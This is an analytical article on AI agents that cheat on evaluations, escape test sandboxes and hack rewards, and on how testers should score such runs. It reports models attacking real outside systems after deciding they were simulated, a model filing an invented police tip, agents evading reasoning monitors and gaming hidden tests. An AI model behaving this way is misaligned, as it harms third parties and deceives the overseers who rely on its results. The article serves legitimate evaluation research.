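In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents more on errors in setting up and running the tests than on any misalignment in the models. Its main reason was that the prompt had told the models they could not reach any systems outside the exercise, so they "arguably reasonably" took the real systems they found for part of it. These exercises often include realistic targets, so a target that looks real is not in itself a clear sign that it is real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still took Anthropic's July view when it covered the September assessment, and denied that any model had decided to break out.

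The explanation fits only two of the four incidents. Mythos 5 and the research model described their surroundings as simulated, but Opus 4.7 did not. When researchers interrupted its transcript to ask, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real. It went ahead because it assumed the company had agreed to take part. The early version of Opus 4.6 also never called its surroundings a simulation, though it nearly always treated the machines as part of the exercise.

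By September, Anthropic had also revised its account of Mythos 5, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay", and had then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the transcript one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs at only 1% of its actions.

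Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might be affecting real systems. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for reading the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it had unexpressed doubts, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

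If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by adding signs to the transcript that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted against the target in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. The model acted differently only when Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet. It then never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

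Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on permission than on how real the company seemed. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns and 67% of reruns with extra proof that the company existed. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing. A note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

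These experiments support the faulty-test view of how to prevent incidents. A clear sentence about what was real or off limits would probably have stopped both models, with almost no effort from the testers. But Mythos 5 carried on despite evidence that it was able to recognise in other circumstances, and the testers' false statement doesn't excuse that. Clear instructions also lose their effect quickly. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

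The research model stopped by itself once it recognised a real company, which made it seem the most reassuring of the group. In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic later restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic ultimately judged the behaviour to be misaligned but narrow. The models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. They did not pursue any goal other than the flag, coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

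### The same fault with different models

Anthropic compared models on a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It based the exercise on its own incidents and the one at UK AISI, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest of the models.

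Since all of these models faced much the same faulty test, the fault cannot explain why one was nearly seven times as likely as another to do serious harm. The absolute rates are less informative, partly because an automated auditor ran the simulation and actively tried to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised them. Also, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. In 24% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it was dealing with were bots or actors.

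In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI examined the excuse that a model thought its targets were simulated. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they recreated the institute's July exercise as a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the people it targeted as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems. The team recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions that it may be in a simulation.

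That seems right, at least about disposition. A model that attacks people whenever it can convince itself they are fake is dangerous to real people, because it will sometimes be wrong. But neither set of experiments tested hacking skill. In its version of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic deliberately made the necessary steps simple so that the result would depend only on the model's willingness.

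### What a fault leaves unexplained

An incident can have serious consequences without requiring much skill. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several smaller cases, some involving websites of US government agencies. In one, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that included a police tip form. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description.

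The tip ended up marked as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and disclosing it "unacceptable". The test was faulty here too, since Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model's judgement was also poor, since a person would hardly need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. But the case is almost no evidence of dangerous capability, because it shows only that Haiku 4.5 can fill in a web form.

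Some other incidents are harder to dismiss, because a faulty test can give an agent an opportunity and a reason to break out, but not the skill to do it. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and no filters, which largely explains why they tried to get out, but not how they found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI and Hugging Face were relying on. A much weaker model given the same impossible task would have failed to get out.

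The flaw in OpenAI's package service was in a sense a fault in the test, but by that standard every successful break-in reveals a faulty test, and the view becomes true by definition. It is more useful to separate faults that testers could have found by checking their own settings from flaws that nobody knew about. The cases can then be sorted by whether the model defeated a barrier that was working as intended.

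| Incident | Fault or choice by the testers | Working barrier | Which view it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | Target failed to start; a management service was open | None defeated | Faulty test |
| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Internet connected by mistake; some targets unavailable | None around the test; apparently weak ones on the outside systems | Mostly faulty test, with some evidence of ability |
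| UK AISI's unsolvable exercise | Task made impossible by mistake | The institute's own security, which held | Faulty test; the attempt is evidence of disposition |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Internet on by choice; some prompts misleading | A human reviewer, who refused the code | Faulty test in part; the attempt is evidence of disposition |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Instructions did not rule out forms | None | Faulty test |
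| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Many tasks that no agent solved; filters off by choice | OpenAI's isolation and Hugging Face's defences, both defeated | Ability |

Faulty tests explain the large majority of incidents, but not the most important one. Counting incidents can't settle whether any model has a dangerous ability, because one real success is enough to establish it.

The two barriers held, but that is only weak evidence that the models could not have defeated them. UK AISI wrote that in several of the July cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". People caught the malicious code, and a more convincing attempt might have got past them. But because both attempts failed, neither case raises the minimum ability that anyone should attribute to these models.

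Anthropic's incidents are the hardest to classify. The models needed no special skill to get onto the internet, but the organisations they broke into were real and had their normal security in place. The models did this without human help, in runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The techniques were basic, so the incidents are weak evidence of what the models could do against well-defended targets. But plenty of organisations are poorly defended, and an agent that can break into them by itself has an ability that matters in practice.

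These incidents also don't show whether the models could have escaped from a properly closed sandbox, since they never had to try. Anthropic now wants its outside testers to check this before a hacking test begins, by telling the model to try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out after the sandbox's builders have already checked it for mistakes, it will be much harder to blame the test.

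## The view that cheating reveals disposition more than ability

Agents given the same chance to cheat on a test often behave very differently, and some researchers think this difference is the main thing the incidents reveal. In their view, how often a model cheats depends on its training and instructions, so a high rate is weak evidence of how dangerous its skills are. A developer that agrees would change the model's training after an incident but would not raise its estimate of the model's abilities.

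If this view is right, more capable models should not cheat more often than less capable ones. Changing a model's training or instructions should also greatly change how often it cheats, while its skills stay about the same. The evidence on training and instructions is fairly good, but the evidence on capability is thinner, and some of it suggests that more capable models do cheat more often.

### Cheating rates and capability

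In July 2026 UK AISI compared how often five models tried to cheat on its hacking exercises without being prompted to. A separate language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and flagged anything forbidden or out of scope. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may have missed some cases, the rates are lower bounds.

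UK AISI tested each model in 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. UK AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that the specifics of training, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats.

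With 475 runs, each of these rates has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, even if the runs were fully independent. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. With five models from two developers, the study would have detected a steep trend with capability but could easily have missed a gentle one. The institute also did not vary any model's training, so its explanation is a reasonable inference that the study did not test directly.

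The rates also combine very different actions. The Decoder reports that the OpenAI models mostly searched the internet or attacked systems other than the target, while the Claude models more often bypassed sandbox restrictions. A run with a forbidden web search counts the same as one with an attack on another machine, although the attack may take far more skill.

It isn't even certain what kind of disposition the cheating rates measure. When UK AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and the institute thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't help settle the question, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases it gave no sign of the forbidden action.

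Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sample of models in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*. They gave 17 models from ten developers one attempt at each of 38 research tasks, with instructions that neither invited nor prohibited reward hacking. All 17 hacked at least three tasks. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' hacking rates and their scores on capability benchmarks. This ranges from −1, if more capable models always hacked less, to 1, if they always hacked more.

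Hacking had a correlation of 0.11 with a general index of reasoning and knowledge, and −0.41 with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Huang and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. The 0.11 comes from 16 models, and by a standard approximation it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. It does not support the idea that more capable models hack more, but it does not rule the idea out.

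Huang and colleagues write that task structure explains much more of the variation in hacking than the choice of model does. The models hacked 30.5% of the time on open-ended research tasks, where the agent often controls how its own work is evaluated, and 2.9% of the time on tasks that required a specific working program. This result is some evidence against putting disposition first, because it suggests that opportunity matters at least as much.

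A negative correlation can also arise without any difference in honesty. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in programming tasks as the gap between an agent's score on tests it can see and its score on hidden ones, and finds that stronger models have smaller gaps. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did worse on the hidden tests because they had not built the underlying system those tests required, possibly in part for lack of skill. A difference in skill may also help explain the −0.41 correlation, since a good programmer has less need of shortcuts.

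The harder tasks in Thaman's benchmark support this explanation. When he made the honest solution more laborious but left the shortcuts unchanged, the exploit rate rose for all thirteen models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though an increase that small in a single model could be chance. A more capable model may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks only because it finds them easy, and start cheating again when testers give it harder ones.

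Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make predictions from tables of data and planted shortcuts that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of UK AISI's runs and hacked its reward in 50.0% of *BaitBench*'s. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, declines to infer any general effect of model size from such comparisons. It asks anyone who publishes a rate to state what they counted, how many independent runs they made, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

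### Finding an opening and acting on it

An agent cannot take a shortcut it has not noticed, so even a count of attempts measures some ability. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing a shortcut from taking it. Its tasks cover ten categories, from mathematics to board games, and most contain a planted clue that leads to forbidden help. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata mentions a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it tries to read the file.

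Overall rates for nine current agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Sol at 71.9%. Opening a file takes hardly any skill, so the sevenfold gap probably comes mostly from differences in what the agents were willing to do. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs and then read them in its next action.

But the comparison with older models is a problem for the view that capability does not matter. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents from the same two developers, and they also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found. Two older models are a small sample, and their rates varied a lot, with GPT-5 cheating on 95% of the photograph tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. Still, the training that makes agents more thorough and persistent may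 also make them cheat more. In that case, capability and cheating would rise together even if neither caused the other.

The most recent figures suggest that developers can break the link between capability and cheating. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests agents for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with OpenAI and Anthropic models having the seven lowest rates. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat. If cheating simply grew with capability, we would not expect these models to cheat the least. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 47% on CheatBench, but the two tests are too different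 to show how much OpenAI improved the model between versions.

### The effects of training and instructions

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models is some of the best evidence that training affects how often a model cheats, because both started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, while their success rates were fairly close, at 77.8% and 81.2%. The gap in exploits appeared in all four kinds of task. Thaman warns that all the training after the shared base differed between the two models, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

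OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident describes how training can produce such a difference. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI says rewards like this can reinforce the behaviour. It searched the records of the training runs behind the attack and found that cheating had become more common as the runs went on. In one of these runs, attempts to probe systems outside the task had also become more common. The probing was especially common when the agent's tools or internet access were missing or broken.

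This explains why the agents were so ready to leave their sandboxes, but it doesn't show that training changed only their disposition. An agent that repeatedly earns rewards for getting around obstacles is also practising doing so. OpenAI's figures show how often agents probed their surroundings during training, but they don't measure whether the agents got better at it.

Experiments with instructions separate disposition from ability more cleanly, because the model stays the same. OpenAI's preliminary finding is that its production software and instructions can make attacks on outside infrastructure about a hundred times rarer. Other researchers have added an explicit rule against cheating to the task and measured the effect.

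| Source | Models | Usual instructions | With a rule against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Phan and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| Phan and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Seven models | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Telling GPT-6 Astra "Don't cheat!" nearly eliminated its cheating. The same words had much less effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated at a slightly higher rate (79.6%) after a politer reminder to do its own work. In BaitBench, warning against reward hacking in the prompt led to a modest improvement, mostly from GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked its reward more often with the warning. How well a model responds to such a rule presumably depends on its training too.

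Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a larger average effect on hacking exercises. He tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, and it reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the stricter wording. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, which is arguably worse, and a lower rate may conceal that shift.

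Smaller changes, such as rewording a prompt, can also matter. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test whose original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which is effectively impossible by honest play. When they replaced that sentence with one about playing "other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra used forbidden help fell from 90% to 15%. Changing the software around a model can have a large effect too. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases in Meta's own software and in 96.6% in a general-purpose scaffold. A cheating rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, software and task.

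### Why the count can stay the same

Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes ignored it on tasks with the same structure. They call reward hacking a "stochastic tendency", meaning that it happens with some probability each time. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the Hugging Face incident, also separates capability from other variables, such as task difficulty and monitoring. A calculation with invented numbers shows how looking only at the number of incidents can mislead.

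Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times, and 5% of the runs contain an opportunity to cheat. The model tries to use 10% of those opportunities and succeeds in 20% of its attempts. The expected number of successful cheats is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1. The developer then releases a second model that is half as likely to try but twice as likely to succeed when it does. The expected number is again 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 1.

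| Expected number in 1,000 runs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an opening | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts | 5 | 2.5 |
| Incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Incidents if someone orders the model to use every opening | 10 | 20 |

The two models would cause the same number of incidents, and the second would look like an improvement because it made fewer attempts. But the second would be twice as dangerous if someone ordered it to attack, because those orders would replace the model's own disposition.

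The actual counts would be even less informative than the expected ones. With one incident expected, there is a 37% chance of seeing none and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, so either model could look better by luck. Counting attempts and successes separately would solve the problem in principle, but testers would need roughly 80 attempts from each model to have a good chance of telling a 20% success rate from a 40% one. At the rates in the example, that means about 16,000 runs of the first model and 32,000 of the second.

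Something like this may have happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a sharp increase in hacking ability, with substantial gains on easy, medium and hard challenges, though Astra still solved none of the hardest ones. The flags and the challenge scores come from different settings, so we can't multiply them as in the example, but they do show that disposition can improve while ability grows.

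A cheating rate is good evidence of how a particular agent behaves under particular conditions, and it can show whether new training or clearer instructions have helped. Testers can also use it to compare models that had the same opportunities to cheat under the same rules. To judge an agent's skill from it, they also need to know how many opportunities the agent had, how many it tried to use and how difficult each one was.

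### The reply from ability

People who take getting around a test's limits as proof of ability can accept all of this, because a single success shows that the model has at least the ability it needed to succeed, no matter how often it tries.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* makes a similar point about a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward in situations that their training had not covered, though in less than 1% of cases. The review takes the low rate to mean that the behaviour is rare, not that the models lack the capability. That is right for this experiment because the behaviour did occur. A rate of zero would have been much harder to interpret, since the models might have been unable to do it or might never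 have tried.

In another part of their study, Huang and colleagues allowed 15 of the models to game the scoring on 16 tasks whose pass marks were above the best honest results they had obtained. The models succeeded in 505 of 677 attempts (74.6%), which suggests that they often refrain from hacks they could carry out. Some of the tasks were different, so this figure is not directly comparable with the rates for unprompted hacking. The models mostly used familiar tricks, and judges gave the hacks an average of 4.2 out of 10 for novelty. The result therefore shows only a modest hidden ability, far from what an agent would need to defeat a company's security.

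OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra gives a more serious example. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to. Overall, it still judged Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Someone who looked only at Astra's ordinary behaviour might never have learned of this ability.

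The record of incidents is therefore a biased sample of what models can do. A badly behaved model displays its abilities without being asked, while a well-behaved model with equal or greater abilities may cause no incidents. The July attack doesn't show that OpenAI's prototype was more skilled than every model that had stayed inside its sandbox, and a low cheating rate isn't a sign of limited skill. Phan and colleagues give a related warning about honesty, that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned.

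UK AISI points out that more capable models may find ways of cheating that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often. OpenAI saw something like this in one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

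Disposition is still part of the danger when the worry is that an agent will act on its own. A highly skilled model that almost never tries to leave its sandbox is safer to run than a less skilled one that tries constantly, provided its good behaviour lasts. But that behaviour can depend on a few words in the prompt, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on CheatBench, and a user who wants the model to carry out an attack will word the prompt differently. To find out what such a user could achieve, testers have to ask the model to attempt an attack.

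## Whether to score a circumvention as a success or a failure

Even in a well-planned test, evaluators have to decide how to score a run in which the model reaches the goal by a forbidden route. People who take the success as proof of ability will want to give the model some credit. Those who blame the test may prefer to discard the run, and those who mainly see a tendency to cheat will mark the task as failed and report the cheating separately. The choice makes little difference for a model that rarely cheats, but it changed a well-known measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.

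### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's 50% time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

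METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of them to find out how long they take. It runs the model several times on each task, marks each run as a pass or a fail, and fits the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ) to the results. Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which p is one half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the same curve in a different notation.

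METR (2026) tested Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallowed, to get a better result. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

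METR normally marks cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded those runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

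The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model passes most of these, its success rate never falls to 50% on the test, so the horizon comes from extending the curve past the data. If a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks, the curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 13 hours. If it completes 80% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon is about 189 hours, and at 85% it is about 850.

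Other choices in the analysis affect the estimates much less. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and that the mix of tasks can raise or lower them by about a factor of two. The pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3. The factor of 24 between Sol's lowest and highest estimates doesn't mean a 24-fold difference in ability. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

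Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that, with cheating marked as failure, Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR instead judged Sol's ability from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend. It believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below High, the next level down from Critical. The two assessments are consistent but not fully independent, since METR used some of OpenAI's numbers.

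In November METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should reduce the need to extend the curve past the data, but evaluators still have to decide how to score a model that cheats on them. In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

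### What each option gets wrong

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly twice and passes the other six times by cheating. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 20% if it counts as failure and 50% if the tester discards the runs where it cheated. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have solved the task in none, some or all of those six runs, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

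Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have done the task honestly every time it cheated. In a software task, this usually credits the model with the wrong skill, because finding an answer is easier than working it out. The error may be smaller in a hacking exercise, where a forbidden route can take as much skill as the permitted one, though it can also take far less. o1-preview got its flag from the test infrastructure, which didn't show whether it could have broken into the intended target, because that target wasn't running.

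Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could never have done the task honestly. It can also hide a more dangerous skill than the one under test. An OpenAI agent that helped break into Hugging Face in July 2026 but never submitted a flag would have failed its ExploitGym task, with the same score as an agent that gave up.

Discarding the runs where the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the others. That is unlikely, because Thaman found that models exploit shortcuts more often when honest work gets harder, so the remaining runs will tend to be the easier ones.

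A tester can instead keep a separate record, marking the intended task as unsolved and describing what the model did and how much skill it took. METR partly did this for Sol by publishing all three estimates and listing cheating among the model's undesirable propensities. But a separate record takes more work and judgement, and it doesn't produce a single number for others to chart.

Testers can record whether an agent broke a rule separately from whether its score is valid. An agent that opens a forbidden file but solves the task without using it has broken a rule, but its score isn't misleading. The score is misleading if an agent finds the published answer through a web search, even if the rules allow the search. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in late 2025 that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model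 intended.

### How far shortcuts inflate scores

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They used a language model to check whether each test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. All three were true of 331 of the 494 passing runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems, mostly because the agents found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The same was true of 24 of the 36 passing runs (66.7%) on AutoLab.

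None of the other sets of runs had a rate above 21.7%, and five had no such cases. The researchers had preselected suspicious runs in another five sets, so the rates for those sets don't describe the whole benchmark. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, 94% of the detector's positive findings were correct, but it found only 76% of the real cases of copying.

Shao and colleagues measured the inflation by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. They could do this in only five cases, and the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale where full marks are 1. The smallest difference was on Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. The largest came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission, which required no cheating. Five cases are too few for a general estimate,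 but they show that counting every pass as a success can inflate a score by half the scale or more.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI audited 3,810 runs, all of which had passed, across five sets of benchmark tasks. They called a pass "unearned" if it didn't reflect the intended skill, and a "violation" if there was also evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test or misrepresented its work to get credit. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the results varied sharply between models.

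| Model | Tasks passed in the comparison | Tasks with a violation | Tasks with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) | 96 |

The scoring rule can reverse a comparison between two models. Fable 5 passed 49 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36, but Fable 5.1 passed 32 without a violation, compared with 13 for Fable 5. Of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 no longer passed, Fable 5 had passed 12 with a violation. NIST had warned that loopholes effectively penalise models that stick more closely to the intent of their instructions, and this looks like an example.

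Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop in violations to better alignment, because the models did not all have the same access to the internet or to stored solutions. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5 (3.0% against 1.5%). Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs to check the automatic judges that produced these figures. The judges matched their labels on all 31 runs where the two researchers agreed, but the check left out the other eight, which were presumably the hardest to classify.

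The rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR finding that o3 hacked its reward in 30.4% of runs on one of the task collections used to measure the time horizon and in 0.7% on another. Discarding those runs would have removed nearly a third of the data from the first collection and almost none from the second.

### Reading the transcripts

All of these options depend on someone noticing the cheating. UK AISI, which ran the five-model comparison of cheating rates, has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes. It says no model has cheated undetected in those results, to the best of its knowledge. But reviewers could have missed some cheating, and the institute expects its current methods to become less effective as models improve. Checking also delays results, and UK AISI worries that outside testers will face pressure to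 work too fast to check properly.

METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. With about a thousand runs per model, a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Any cheating the reviewers miss is counted as an honest success. Marking cheating as failure is therefore cautious only if the reviewers find nearly all of it, and even Sol's 11.3 hours could be too high.

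METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less in this way, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A fall in recorded cheating is hard to interpret unless the testers explain how they looked for cheating.

### Choosing a record for the purpose

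| How the tester scores the run | Estimate for Sol | Main error | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Over 270 hours | Credits the model with a skill it may not have used | Hacking tests in which the forbidden route took the skill under test |
| Failure | 11.3 hours | Treats all cheating as inability and can hide other skills | Comparing how much honest work models can do |
| Discarded | 71 hours | Tends to remove the hardest tasks | Broken tasks, if the tester drops them for every model |
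| Separate record | No single figure | Depends on reviewers' judgement | Assessing dangerous capability |

For most published comparisons, scoring a circumvention as a failure is the best default because it doesn't reward cheating. But that score is a poor basis for a safety decision if the tester records nothing else. Someone assessing danger needs to know which barrier the model got past, whether the barrier was working, and the hardest step the model completed.

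None of the four options shows how well the model would have done without the shortcut. To find out, testers have to close the shortcut and run the task again. Luo and colleagues did this with a task in which three models had retrieved a published answer instead of working it out. After the repair, Fable 5 solved the task honestly in one of three attempts, and the other two models failed all of theirs. A repair can also be incomplete. In another task, the researchers blocked the route that an agent had used, but in one of seven later attempts an agent found the protected material elsewhere.

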